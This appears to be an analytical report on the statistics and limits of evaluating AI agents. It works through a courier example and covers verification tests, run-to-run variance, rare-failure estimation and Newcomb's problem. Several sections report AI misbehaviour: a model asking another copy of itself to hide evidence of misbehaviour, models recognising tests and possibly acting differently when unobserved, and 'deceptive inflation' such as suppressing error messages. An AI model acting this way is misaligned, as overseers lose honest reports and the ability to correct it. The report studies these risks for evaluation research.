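The sequence $\tilde{h} = (\tilde{x}_0, \tilde{x}_1, \dots)$ now contains every act, and also the reasons for it if they are stored in memory. A failed theft appears as an act and a plan, even though no parcel is missing. For any rule that scores states, acts and reasons together, some function $\tilde{U}$ on enlarged sequences gives the same scores. The shopkeeper can assign 10 to a noon delivery made by driving lawfully and 0 to one made by driving on the hard shoulder, and the evaluator can average the results as before.

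This answers the objection to scoring state sequences in general, but not the complaint about actual records, since a real evaluator has only what somebody wrote down. Goodwin's umbrella example suggests an easier remedy in some cases: change the task so that the hidden fact shows in an ordinary state.

Enlarging the state also creates a problem. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* points out that if rewards may depend on the whole history of acts and observations, every policy is optimal under some reward function. For example, a function could give 1 to every run in which a courier does exactly what this courier does, and 0 to every other run. He would then be optimal even if he never delivered a parcel. This doesn't affect a neutral evaluator as long as the agent fixes her objectives before the trials. It is a serious problem for anyone trying to infer her objectives from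 her behaviour, because almost any behaviour will fit some objective.

Some facts about a system are not part of any single run. For example, whether the courier would have stopped for a child who never stepped into the road is a fact about his policy. An evaluator could add the policy to the state if the system is a program with readable code, but it cannot do this for a courier.

### An enlarged state must still be observed

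The evaluator still needs a way to read $m_t$. For an AI model, the nearest thing to a record of reasons is the chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer or action. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought. This text is useful only if the model has no strong incentive to disguise it. METR welcomed OpenAI's policy of not training against the chain of thought, which reduces the pressure on a model to conceal its intentions. OpenAI also told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

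METR was reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, since a company that catches overt cheating would probably also catch something worse. By the same reasoning, METR might worry more about a later model with a much cleaner record, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. Deeper access can also weaken an evaluator's independence. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on non-public information.

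The general name for this difficulty is *partial observability*. The evaluator sees $y_t = g(x_t)$, where $g$ hides part of the state, and the best score it can calculate is an expectation:

$$\hat{U}(y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,U(h) \mid y_0, y_1, \dots, y_T\,\right].$$

Suppose past checks show that when a courier's handset displays "delivered" at noon, the parcel has arrived 95% of the time and is otherwise lost. If an arrival is worth 10 and a loss 0, the evaluator can score each such report as 9.5, and its average over many ordinary days will be right. But a courier who learns how the scoring works can dump every parcel and still press the button. The evaluator will keep giving him 9.5 a day when the true score is 0. An AI assistant that installs software could do something similar by suppressing error messages, because the user may then be unable to tell whether anything went wrong. Leon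 Lang, Davis Foote, Stuart Russell, Erik Jenner and Scott Emmons studied evaluators in this position, and they call it deceptive inflation when a system makes its performance look better than it is. Emmons discusses their paper in a podcast interview, AXRP's *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024).

### Hidden facts that someone could check

An evaluator may be able to find out a fact that it has not seen. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, a woman in Dominica donates to a malaria charity to save a life in Africa. She will probably never see the result, but somebody could check. The essay contrasts her with someone who cares about the well-being of an invisible monster whose condition affects nothing else in the world, so no experiment could ever show whether he had helped it.

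In one of the essay's examples, two hypotheses disagree about which of two actions earns the reward, but the resulting states look the same, so no number of rounds gives evidence for either hypothesis. If the hypotheses are equally likely and a correct action is worth 1, every policy has an expected score of 0.5 a round, while a system given the true hypothesis would earn 1. More trials do not help the evaluator either, because none of them adds any information.

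The essay proves a more hopeful result for objectives that depend only on differences some experiment could detect. Under some technical conditions, there is always an experiment that gives an unbiased estimate of the reward at the moment the experiment began. However, the experiment may destroy what it measures. In the essay's example, a machine shapes scrap metal into paperclips inside a shuttered box. Opening the shutter reveals the metal but sets the machinery moving wildly, which ruins the paperclips.

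Repeated trials are a good solution when checking an item would spoil it. If a shopkeeper sells sealed jars that spoil when opened, the evaluator can open a random 20 of 200 delivered jars and apply the result to the rest. The estimate is unbiased as long as the couriers can't tell which jars the evaluator will open. If an objective depends on past events, someone also has to record them, since the evaluator may not be able to reconstruct them.

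Sometimes the evaluator can see everything and still lack a fact it needs. In the essay's example, a robot has to sort gold and silver balls by weight. It can see the position and colour of every ball but does not know which metal is heavier. Weighing one ball of each metal would show which is heavier.

### A system that aims at the true state

Michael Cohen, in *Not Deceiving the Evaluator*, approaches the problem from the system's side. He asks what kind of system would have no reason to exploit an evaluator's blind spots. In his construction, the evaluator watches the same actions and observations as the system, forms a belief about the state, and gives a reward. The system does not know the evaluator's utility function $u$ or its starting beliefs. It assumes that the evaluator samples a possible state sequence from its current belief and reports the utility of that sequence. An ordinary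 learner would maximise the total of these rewards. Cohen's system instead chooses

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,u(h)\,\right],$$

where $h$ is the true sequence of states. It therefore aims for the score that the evaluator would give if it knew what had really happened, and uses the rewards only as evidence about $u$.

One commenter worked out a simple case in which states have labels from 0 to 10 and each action moves the system to the state with the same label. The utility is equally likely to be the sum of the labels or the negative of that sum. A system that always takes the same action has an expected utility of 0. A system does better if it moves to 5, looks at the reward, and then moves to 10 if the reward is positive or to 0 if it is negative. Its utility is then 15 or −5, which averages 5.

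Cohen conjectured that such a system would not try to deceive the evaluator. The system can learn more about $u$ from the evaluator's rewards when the evaluator knows more about the state, so it has an interest in keeping the evaluator informed.

Another commenter asked how deception could arise when the evaluator sees everything that the system sees. Cohen replied with an example in which the evaluator starts from a mistaken belief. One state is worth 10 per step, and another, which looks identical, is worth −1. The system can try honestly for the good state and may fail, or it can use a trick that leads to the lookalike. The evaluator is 8/9 sure that the trick has no effect in its situation, so when it sees what looks like the good state, it assigns a probability of 4/5 to that being the good state. The rewards it gives then average $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times (-1) = 7.8$ per step, although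 the true value is −1. A system that maximised reward would use the trick, whereas Cohen's makes the honest attempt.

Another objection was that a rational evaluator who disagrees with the system about the facts may do better to misreport their preferences, to steer the system towards the policy the evaluator thinks best. Cohen accepted this, and doubted that in general each side could have a policy that was optimal against the other's. He thought a human evaluator would still be wise to report honestly. Another commenter objected that it is unclear who counts as the evaluator and what counts as deceiving a less capable one. Cohen answered that the evaluator is a person who sits at a computer and enters rewards, and that the system's design does not use the concept of deception.

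The second answer is reasonable, but nobody can prove the conjecture without an agreed definition of deception, and Cohen did not offer a proof. He also acknowledged that real people do not produce rewards by sampling from their beliefs, so the system's model of them would be wrong in ways that might matter. The honest system and the reward maximiser can also produce the same observations, so a neutral evaluator needs some other way to find out which one it is scoring.

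### What two questions can establish

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) show that an evaluator can learn a lot if it can question the system as well as watch it. They compare their method to a driving test, in which a few well-chosen questions should show whether a machine's policy is good by a person's standards, and one of their theorems requires only two questions.

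The tester begins by putting the person's reward for each state on a scale from 0, for the worst state, to 1, for the best. For every other state $s$, it builds an environment with two actions. The system can stay in $s$ forever, or take a gamble that leads permanently to the best state with probability $\alpha_s$ and to the worst state otherwise. The tester builds this environment twice, with slightly different gambles:

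$$\alpha^L_s = R(s) - \delta, \qquad \alpha^U_s = R(s) + \delta, \qquad \delta = \frac{\epsilon(1-\gamma)}{2}.$$

(If either probability would fall outside the range from 0 to 1, the tester uses 0 or 1, whichever is nearer.) $\epsilon$ is the largest loss the person will tolerate, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which sets how much a reward is worth if it comes one step later. In each environment, the tester asks for the system's complete policy. To pass, in every state the system must stay when the gambles are slightly worse than fair and gamble when they are slightly better than fair.

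These are the gambles that revealed the shopkeeper's own value for an evening delivery, which is 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 1$, the margin $\delta$ is 0.05, so the system must refuse a 0.65 chance of a noon delivery and accept a 0.75 chance. A system that valued an evening delivery at 0.5 would fail by accepting the first gamble, and one that valued it at 0.9 would fail by refusing the second.

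To pass, a system must assign every state a value within $\delta$ of the person's. Brown and colleagues prove that she then loses at most $\epsilon$ under the system's policy in any environment with the same states and rewards, even if the actions and their effects are completely different. In the example, the largest possible total is 10, and she loses at most a tenth of that. An average over trials cannot provide a comparable guarantee because it covers only the environments the trials came from.

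The answer to each of the test's two questions is a whole policy, so with a million states the tester receives about two million choices. Brown and colleagues also study tests with smaller questions, in which the system chooses between two sequences of states. On a small grid with a goal, plain ground and water, two such choices are enough to verify any rational robot that describes the states by the same features as the tester. The robot chooses between reaching the goal and continuing to wander, and between crossing ground and crossing water. In a driving simulation with an artificial "person" as the standard, the best tests were 100% accurate, and one of these needed only six questions. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72%.

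### What fails without the assumptions

The two-question theorem assumes that the system is rational, meaning that it always chooses an action that is best by some reward function of its own. This assumption lets the tester draw conclusions about environments that it never built. Without it, the choices between staying and gambling show only how the system behaves in those two environments. The proof also has to exclude a system that values every state equally. Any policy is rational for such a system, so it could pass the test by chance and then do anything.

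Brown and colleagues prove that a tester who can only sample an unknown policy's actions cannot establish with certainty, from any finite number of samples, that the policy is always optimal. A system that picks at random between a right and a wrong action will choose correctly 20 times in a row about once in a million tests, which is rare enough for most purposes. Rare errors are harder to exclude, because a system that goes wrong once in a thousand choices has a 90% chance of passing 100 checks.

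Testing can fail in a different way when a system can recognise a test, and more samples of the same kind may not fix this. The system could answer both questions as the shopkeeper wants and then follow a different policy at work. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that when a system's behaviour may depend on signs that it is being evaluated, a finite set of behavioural tests can fit several different hidden dispositions. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the test environment and showed considerable awareness of its situation. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that current assessments of whether AI models have dangerous tendencies are less reliable than their developers claim. Good test results alone cannot rule out that a model behaves differently when nobody is testing it, though none of this shows that any given model does.

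The evaluator must also be able to build the environments. It can do so in a simulation, where it controls what every action does, but nobody can build a real town in which a courier can exchange any evening delivery for a lottery between delivery at noon and no delivery. The evaluator could describe the lottery and ask the courier what he would do, but his answer may differ from what he would choose.

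Reading the system's code would avoid some of these problems, but it runs into limits of computation. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) collects the relevant results. Checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. For systems that can run any program, a 2026 result by Agarwal shows that no procedure can always decide whether the system has a given non-trivial alignment property across all inputs. These results concern the hardest cases. If a delivery program chooses between two roads based on whether a forecast is good or bad, the evaluator only needs to check both forecasts.

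## How much a finite number of trials can show

The law of large numbers describes what happens to an average score as the number of trials grows without limit, but a real evaluator can run only finitely many. People who distrust averages doubt that a practical number of trials is enough to support a conclusion. Whether they are right depends on how widely the scores vary and whether the results that matter are common enough to appear in the trials.

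### The standard error

Suppose an evaluator runs $n$ independent trials, and the scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The variances of independent scores add, so the total score has a variance of $n\sigma^2$. The average is the total divided by $n$, which divides the variance by $n^2$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{U}_n) = \frac{n\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

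To halve the standard error, the evaluator must run four times as many trials.

Courier A has an expected score of 8 and a standard deviation of 4, and courier B always scores 7. The evaluator wrongly ranks A below B if A misses more than 30% of his deliveries during the test.

| Days | Standard error of A's average | Chance of ranking A below B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 20% |
| 10 | 1.26 | 12% |
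| 100 | 0.4 | 0.6% |

After ten days there is also a 20% chance that the two couriers tie. Ten days are too few to settle which courier is better on average, but a hundred are enough.

The evaluator normally has to estimate $\sigma$ from the same trials, which can go badly wrong. A delivers by noon on ten days running 11% of the time, and the estimate of $\sigma$ is then zero. Wassily Hoeffding proved a bound in 1963 that needs only the limits of the scores. If every score lies between $a$ and $b$, then

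$$\Pr\left(\bar{U}_n \le V(\pi) - \varepsilon\right) \le \exp\left(-\frac{2n\varepsilon^2}{(b-a)^2}\right).$$

With scores from 0 to 10 and a margin of 1, the bound is 14% after 100 days, far above the true probability of 0.6%. It takes 231 days to fall below 1%. The bound is this loose because it has to hold for every distribution of scores between 0 and 10.

### The same days for both systems

An evaluator can often learn more from the same number of trials by running two systems under the same conditions. The courier who turns off the motorway when it jams and arrives in the evening scores 10 on clear days and 7 on jammed days, so he averages 9.4 to A's 8. If the evaluator tests the two on different sets of ten days, A comes out ahead about 13% of the time because A may get better traffic. If they go out on the same ten days, A can never come out ahead, although they tie if none of the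 days is jammed.

In general, if $X$ and $Y$ are the two systems' scores,

$$\mathrm{Var}(X - Y) = \mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Y) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X, Y).$$

For these two couriers, the variance is $16 + 1.44 - 9.6 = 7.84$ on shared days and 17.44 on separate ones, so pairing more than halves the number of days needed. Pairing makes no difference when comparing A with B, because B scores 7 whatever the traffic. It increases the variance if two systems do well on opposite kinds of day, because the covariance is then negative.

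Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measures how much pairing helps in tests of language models. Wang splits the variance of a score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from a model's different answers to the same question. Suppose two models each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. If the evaluator ignores the pairing and uses one attempt per problem, the models' scores must differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. Comparing the models problem by problem reduces this to 8 points, and averaging over many attempts at each problem as well reduces it to between 2 and 4.

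More attempts at the same questions don't reduce the variance that comes from the choice of questions. Wang notes that someone who cares only about those questions can ignore this variance, as with a driving test whose questions are published in advance. Most evaluators want to know how a system would do on other questions of the same kind, so they need more questions as well as more attempts.

### How much AI systems vary between runs

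Recent measurements show that an AI system's results can vary a good deal even when the task stays the same. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three models on 500 software-repair tasks. They ran each model in two harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and carry out its commands, and at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word. Ten runs of each combination produced 60,000 attempts.

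For a single combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A temperature of zero should make every run identical, but one model's scores at that setting ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Rounding errors and the way servers group requests can change a word, and everything that follows depends on that word. In one pair of runs, the first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words) were the same, but the model then searched a single file in one run and a whole directory in the other. The run that searched the single file failed, and the other succeeded.

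Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, studied one task in much greater depth. AI systems had to improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late. Each program was then tested on a million flights that the systems had never seen and scored by AUC, the probability that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Six pairings of a harness with a model made 52 runs each. After runs that broke the task's data rules were removed, the standard deviation of AUC across a typical pairing's runs was 0.0107, larger than the gap of 0.0095 between the best and worst pairings' averages. Very little of the variation between runs came from the scoring, since the sample of test flights contributed an error of only about 0.0005.

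When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared two pairings on the same model by three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead in 28% to 44% of all possible draws. They estimate the number of runs needed with a standard approximation. The difference between two averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. For an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the 5% level, the gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which gives

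$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\text{gap}^2}$$

runs of each system. To tell apart the harnesses that differed most on a given model, an evaluator would need about 39 runs of each on one model and 113 on another. For the software-repair tasks, where a typical standard deviation was 1.5 points, the same formula gives 9 runs to detect a difference of 2 points and 36 to detect 1 point.

The flight experiment could still detect real differences. Replacing one model with a larger one from the same family raised the average by 7.1 standard errors, so the improvement was almost certainly real. But if a team had run each model only once, the smaller one would have scored higher 28% of the time. More runs make the average more certain, but they don't make any single run more predictable. A team that only wants one good program may not need to know the averages, since keeping the best rule-abiding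 result from three attempts raised the typical score by 0.0081.

Scores also vary widely in other tests. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests AI systems on office software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one attempt at a task and 0.10 on another. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) attributes about 54% of the variance in its scores to differences between repeated runs of the same configuration. With enough runs, however, the top of its ranking stayed the same in at least 99% of resamplings of the data. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) gave AI systems 64 trials on each question and still found wide confidence intervals for individual questions. If a system answers a question correctly half the time, the 95% interval after 64 trials is about 12 percentage points either way.

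### Sixty ratings from three policies

The formula $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ requires independent trials, but many tests have nested repetitions. In the RDA paper, *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), the AI judge's 60 ratings for each task consist of four ratings per video, with five videos for each of three trained policies. These ratings are not independent, because ratings of the same video all depend on what happened in it and videos of the same policy all depend on what that policy learned.

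Let $\sigma_p$ be the standard deviation between policies, $\sigma_v$ between videos of one policy, and $\sigma_r$ between ratings of one video. The variance of the average is then

$$\frac{\sigma_p^2}{3} + \frac{\sigma_v^2}{15} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{60}.$$

Suppose all three standard deviations are 0.5 on the judge's scale from 1 to 5. The standard error is then 0.32, but an evaluator who treated the 60 ratings as independent would report 0.11. With only three policies, more videos and ratings could never bring the true standard error below 0.29. Fifteen policies with one video and one rating each would reduce it to 0.22 with a quarter as many ratings.

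The layered design is practical because a video takes few resources to make, whereas training runs for 50 million simulated steps on the simpler tasks. Whether three policies are too few depends on what the agent is buying. A factory that wants to use the training method needs to know how much its results vary from one policy to the next. For a factory buying one finished robot, the other two policies are irrelevant, and it has five videos of the robot it will get.

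### A clean record over 300 trials

Trials can also show that something bad seldom happens. In *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020) ask how many trials a machine trained by reward needs before it is released. They worry that the rewards may omit something too obvious to mention. In their example, self-driving cars earn rewards for avoiding accidents, keeping to the legal speed and driving smoothly. One day all the cars stop, and the confused passengers get out. The cars then lock their doors and drive away at exactly the legal speed, with no passengers to disturb them. Anyone watching would see that this was wrong, although nobody had written a rule against it.

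The paper represents the watcher's judgement by an *alignment verifier*,

$$R_a : S^* \to \{0, 1\},$$

where $S^*$ is the set of state sequences. The verifier gives 1 to a sequence that is aligned with human interests and 0 to one that is not. A distribution $P$ over sequences is *δ-aligned* if

$$P\left[R_a(\bar{s}) = 1\right] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

This is the device from the start of the report, but with only two possible scores. A policy is δ-aligned if its expected score is at least $1 - \delta$.

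Trials on real roads could kill people, so the test takes place in a simulator, called a *buffered* environment. It has the same observations and actions as the real world but its own set of states, $\hat{S}$, and a function $\mu : S \to \hat{S}$ converts each real state into a simulated one. A policy $\pi$ produces a distribution $\hat{P}_\pi$ over simulated sequences. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues then assume that a person who watches a simulated sequence can always tell whether it is aligned, which they call the human validator assumption.

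Their theorem is that if a person watches at least

$$m = \frac{\ln(1/\nu)}{\delta}$$

randomly sampled sequences and finds all of them aligned, then $\hat{P}_\pi$ is δ-aligned with probability at least $1 - \nu$. To prove it, let $\delta'$ be the true probability that a sequence is misaligned. All $m$ independent sequences are aligned with probability $(1-\delta')^m$. For every $x$, $1 - x \le e^{-x}$, because the straight line $1-x$ touches the curve $e^{-x}$ at zero and lies below it everywhere else. (The paper misprints this inequality as $e^x \le 1 - x$.) So if $\delta' > \delta$,

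$$(1-\delta')^m \le e^{-\delta' m} < e^{-\delta m} \le \nu.$$

For $\nu = 0.05$, the evaluator needs 300 trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate above 1%, and about 3 million to rule out a rate above one in a million. These numbers don't depend on how complicated the system is.

The phrase "with probability at least $1-\nu$" means that a bad policy seldom passes the test, but many of the policies that pass may still be bad. Suppose that for every policy that never fails, 20 policies that fail 1% of the time also take the 300-trial test. About one of the 20 will pass, so about half of the policies that pass are bad. A designer who keeps retraining until a policy passes could easily create this situation.

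Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures how far a clean test, one with no failures, should change an evaluator's opinion. Red-team evaluations are deliberate attempts to make an AI model produce harmful output. If the evaluator is deciding whether a model does so on 1% of attempts or on 0.5%, a clean record over 520 attempts divides the odds of the higher rate by about 14. Even one failure would favour the lower rate, because about five would be expected at 1%. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same clean record divides the odds by only 1.3. Kaur calculates that if evaluators can run at most 100,000 attempts, a clean test cannot halve the odds once the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

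Small tests can also be unfair to good systems. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes an exam in which a robot skill had to succeed in at least 95 of 100 episodes with no safety aborts. A skill that aborts 1% of the time passes the no-abort rule 37% of the time. Five skills met the success standard and failed only because of aborts. Four of them took 300 more trials each. Two of the four had identical exam results, with one abort each, but in the longer test one hardly ever aborted and the other aborted about 1% of the time.

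### Harm that the watcher cannot see

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the human validator assumption can fail. In their example, a chatbot earns rewards for making people happy and discovers that less intelligent people are happier, so it steers its users towards a life of carelessness and fun. If the simulator does not represent intelligence explicitly, a person watching the sequences will not notice the decline. They compare this to a theory that lead dishes gradually dulled the minds of Rome's rulers, and call it "the matrix problem", after the film. The paper leaves open when the assumption holds and what to do when it does not. More trials cannot help, because the watcher would approve the three-millionth sequence as readily as the first. (Mistakes about things that the watcher can see are a separate problem.)

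The verifier also evaluates only states, not actions. The paper uses this to prove that learning from a fixed set of examples is safe by its definition, because a learner's answers do not affect which examples come up. But this also means the verdict is the same whatever the learner answers, so it does not test the learner. An agent who cares about the answers has to include them in the state.

The theorem also doesn't cover harm that the simulator leaves out. If robot cars work as designed but put professional drivers out of work and cause unrest, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues count this as a side effect of technology in general, not a failure of alignment. That exception may be reasonable in a definition of alignment, but a neutral evaluator can't make it if the agent's objectives take unrest into account.

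### The courier with the rare accident

A verifier treats all failures alike, but an agent's scores may not. Suppose a new courier C replaces the earlier C, who followed the traffic forecasts. He scores 9 every day, except that one day in a thousand he has an accident that scores −5,000. His expected score is

$$0.999 \times 9 + 0.001 \times (-5{,}000) \approx 4.$$

He is therefore much worse than A or B. But a 100-day test has no accidents with probability $0.999^{100} \approx 0.90$, in which case his average is exactly 9 and he ranks first. If there is an accident, his average is −41 or lower. No 100-day test can give an average near 4, even though the expected average is the correct value, 4.

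The spread of the scores also fails to reveal the problem. C's true standard deviation is about 158, so his average over 100 days has a standard error of about 16. But an evaluator who estimates the standard deviation from 100 identical scores gets zero, and reports the 9 as if it were certain. The tail measures discussed earlier fail in the same way, since the worst 20% of these days also average 9. Hoeffding's bound is valid only if the evaluator knows that a score of −5,000 is possible. With that range, guaranteeing an error of less than 1 point with 95% confidence takes about 46 million days. A calculation that uses C's true standard deviation gives about 96,000 days. Even after 5,000 days, there is a 4% chance that C has had at most one accident and still ranks above B.

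A better report on the 100 clean days would separate ordinary days from accidents. The ordinary days score 9. At 95% confidence, the absence of accidents shows only that they happen on fewer than about 3% of days, so C's expected score could be anywhere from 9 down to −139. The shopkeeper can't rank him from a range this wide, but can see from it that the test was inconclusive.

### Making rare failures common

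Showing by trials alone that failures are very rare takes an impractical number of trials. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that if a billion people run AI systems continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure could happen many times. Ruling out a higher rate this way would take about 3 billion trials without a failure.

*Importance sampling* reduces the number by making failures artificially common and then correcting for it. Suppose a simulator can make the roads icy enough that courier C has an accident on one day in ten, and that this changes nothing else about his days. Each simulated accident then counts as a hundredth of an accident, because accidents are a hundred times more common in the simulator than on the real road. In symbols, if sequence $h$ has probability $p(h)$ in the real environment and $q(h)$ in the altered one, the estimated failure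 rate is

$$\hat{p}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(h_i)}{q(h_i)}\, F(h_i),$$

where $F$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A hundred icy days would contain about ten accidents and estimate the rate as 0.001, with a standard error of 0.0003. A hundred ordinary days would have a standard error of 0.0032. If the evaluator already knows that ordinary days score 9, the error in C's expected score falls from 16 points to 1.5.

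Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply this method to language models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They first show that sampling one answer per question can mislead. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to only 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but after 10,000 attempts at each request, it had answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. Angell and colleagues then altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Harmless rewording of a request sometimes changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording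 may not hold for another.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, regularly shift the sampling budget towards partial answers that look more likely to end in failure, without using an altered model. An evaluator could do something similar with simulated couriers by starting extra runs from each moment when a van begins to skid and giving each of those runs less weight.

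Like AIVAT, importance sampling depends on known probabilities. A language model supplies the probability of every word it writes, so Angell and colleagues can calculate the weights exactly. But nobody knows exactly how much more likely an accident is on an icy road, and an error in that figure causes an error in the estimate. The altered environment must also allow every kind of failure that can happen in the real one. If some of C's accidents happen only in summer, simulating icy roads will not reveal them.

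### What would settle the matter

For common failures, more trials settle the dispute, and the evaluator can calculate roughly how many are needed. It should first ask the agent how large a difference would change her decision. If it chooses the difference after seeing the results, it will tend to choose one that chance has enlarged, and the calculation will then give too few trials.

For rare failures, the evaluator can calculate which failure rate matters to the agent. If accidents happen with probability $p$, C's expected score is $9 - 5{,}009p$, so he beats A only if $p$ is below about 1 in 5,000. Establishing that $p$ is this low at 95% confidence would take about 15,000 days without an accident, or 41 years for one courier.

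In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that test fleets of self-driving cars would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to demonstrate their safety in terms of deaths and injuries. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about the report, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles. This is the same calculation as $\ln(1/\nu)/\delta$, with each mile as a trial.

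By June 2026 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver. The company reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. By its figures, that is about 3 such crashes instead of 58, a difference far too large to be due to chance. But at RAND's rate, human drivers would have caused only about 3 deaths over that distance, so even no deaths at all would fall just short of showing with 95% confidence that Waymo's cars have a lower death rate. Waymo also drove these miles after putting its cars into service, so passengers and other road users bore the risk of the test.

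A simulator could run 15,000 deliveries in an afternoon without endangering anyone. Those runs would settle the question about C only if accidents happened in the simulator as often as they do on the road, and for the same reasons.

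## What counts as another trial of the same situation

No two deliveries are alike in every detail, on a road or in a simulator. An evaluator who averages over a hundred of them has to decide which features every trial must share and which may vary. This decision often makes little difference, but sometimes two sensible choices rank the same systems in opposite orders. Running more trials doesn't resolve the disagreement, because it only makes each ranking more certain.

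### Newcomb's problem

The best-known example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A player faces a transparent box that holds \$1,000 and an opaque box that holds either \$1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). The day before, a predictor guessed what she would do. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected her to one-box and left the box empty if it expected her to two-box. The predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make. The player knows all this, and nothing she does now can change what is in the opaque box.

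Suppose 500 one-boxers and 500 two-boxers play, and the predictor is wrong about exactly 1% of each group.

| Opaque box | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 495 players, \$1,000,000 each | 5 players, \$1,001,000 each |
| Empty | 5 players, \$0 each | 495 players, \$1,000 each |
| Average over all players | \$990,000 | \$11,000 |

One-boxers are far richer on average, but two-boxers get \$1,000 more in both rows above the average row. If a trial starts before the prediction, the predictor makes a new one each time, and one-boxing has the higher average. If a trial starts with the box already full, or already empty, two-boxing gets \$1,000 more than one-boxing every time.

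The difficulty arises because the formula for the expected score assumes that the probability of each environment does not depend on the policy. This is true of the motorway, which jams on 20% of days whoever is driving. It is not true of the opaque box, which is full for 99% of one-boxers and 1% of two-boxers, so the evaluator has to decide whose percentage to use.

Gallow (2019), in *Riches and Rationality*, stages the dispute as a conversation between Erica, who one-boxes, and Chloe, who two-boxes. The two of them find that one formula covers both of their positions. If $K$ stands for the contents of the opaque box and $V(A, K)$ for the winnings from choice $A$ with those contents, then

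$$R(A \mid B) = \sum_K P(K \mid B)\, V(A, K)$$

is the average from choosing $A$ when the boxes are as someone who chooses $B$ would usually find them. With a 99% accurate predictor, the four averages are:

| | Boxes as one-boxers find them | Boxes as two-boxers find them |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | \$990,000 | \$10,000 |
| Take both boxes | \$991,000 | \$11,000 |

Erica compares the \$990,000 that one-boxers get with the \$11,000 that two-boxers get. Chloe compares choices within a column, where two-boxing always pays \$1,000 more.

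Erica follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Chloe follows causal decision theory, which recommends the action with the best expected effects.

### "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers often argue that causal decision theory recommends the worse option, because everybody can see in advance that one-boxers will end up richer on average. This argument is usually called "Why ain'cha rich?", after the taunt that goes with it.

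In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, Gibbard and Harper (1978) concluded instead that if someone predicts behaviour well and rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. Lewis agreed in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). He wrote that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million in front of them when they chose.

Lewis then asked whether one-boxers had to accept this moral too, and concluded that they did not. He imagined a predictor who leaves the million only for people who make the choice that evidential decision theory calls irrational. If that choice is one-boxing, then one-boxing is excellent news, because it means the million is probably there, and so the theory recommends it after all. The same happens if the choice is two-boxing. If the theory is indifferent, the predictor never leaves a million. Two-boxing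 is then better by \$1,000, so the theory is not indifferent. Since every case ends in a contradiction, nobody can announce a reward for choices that evidential decision theory calls irrational, whereas Newcomb's predictor openly rewards what causal theorists regard as irrational. Lewis called the result a standoff, since each side could consistently keep its view.

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, illustrates the two-boxers' reply with a variant called Bluecomb, in which an observer fills the opaque box for people with blue eyes. Every month, blue-eyed Blue takes only the opaque box and green-eyed Green takes both. Blue gets rich, but only because of his eyes, and he forgoes \$1,000 a month by leaving the other box. Wells thinks the same explanation fits Newcomb's problem. If the predictor works from a brain scan, only people with one kind of brain get the chance of a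 million.

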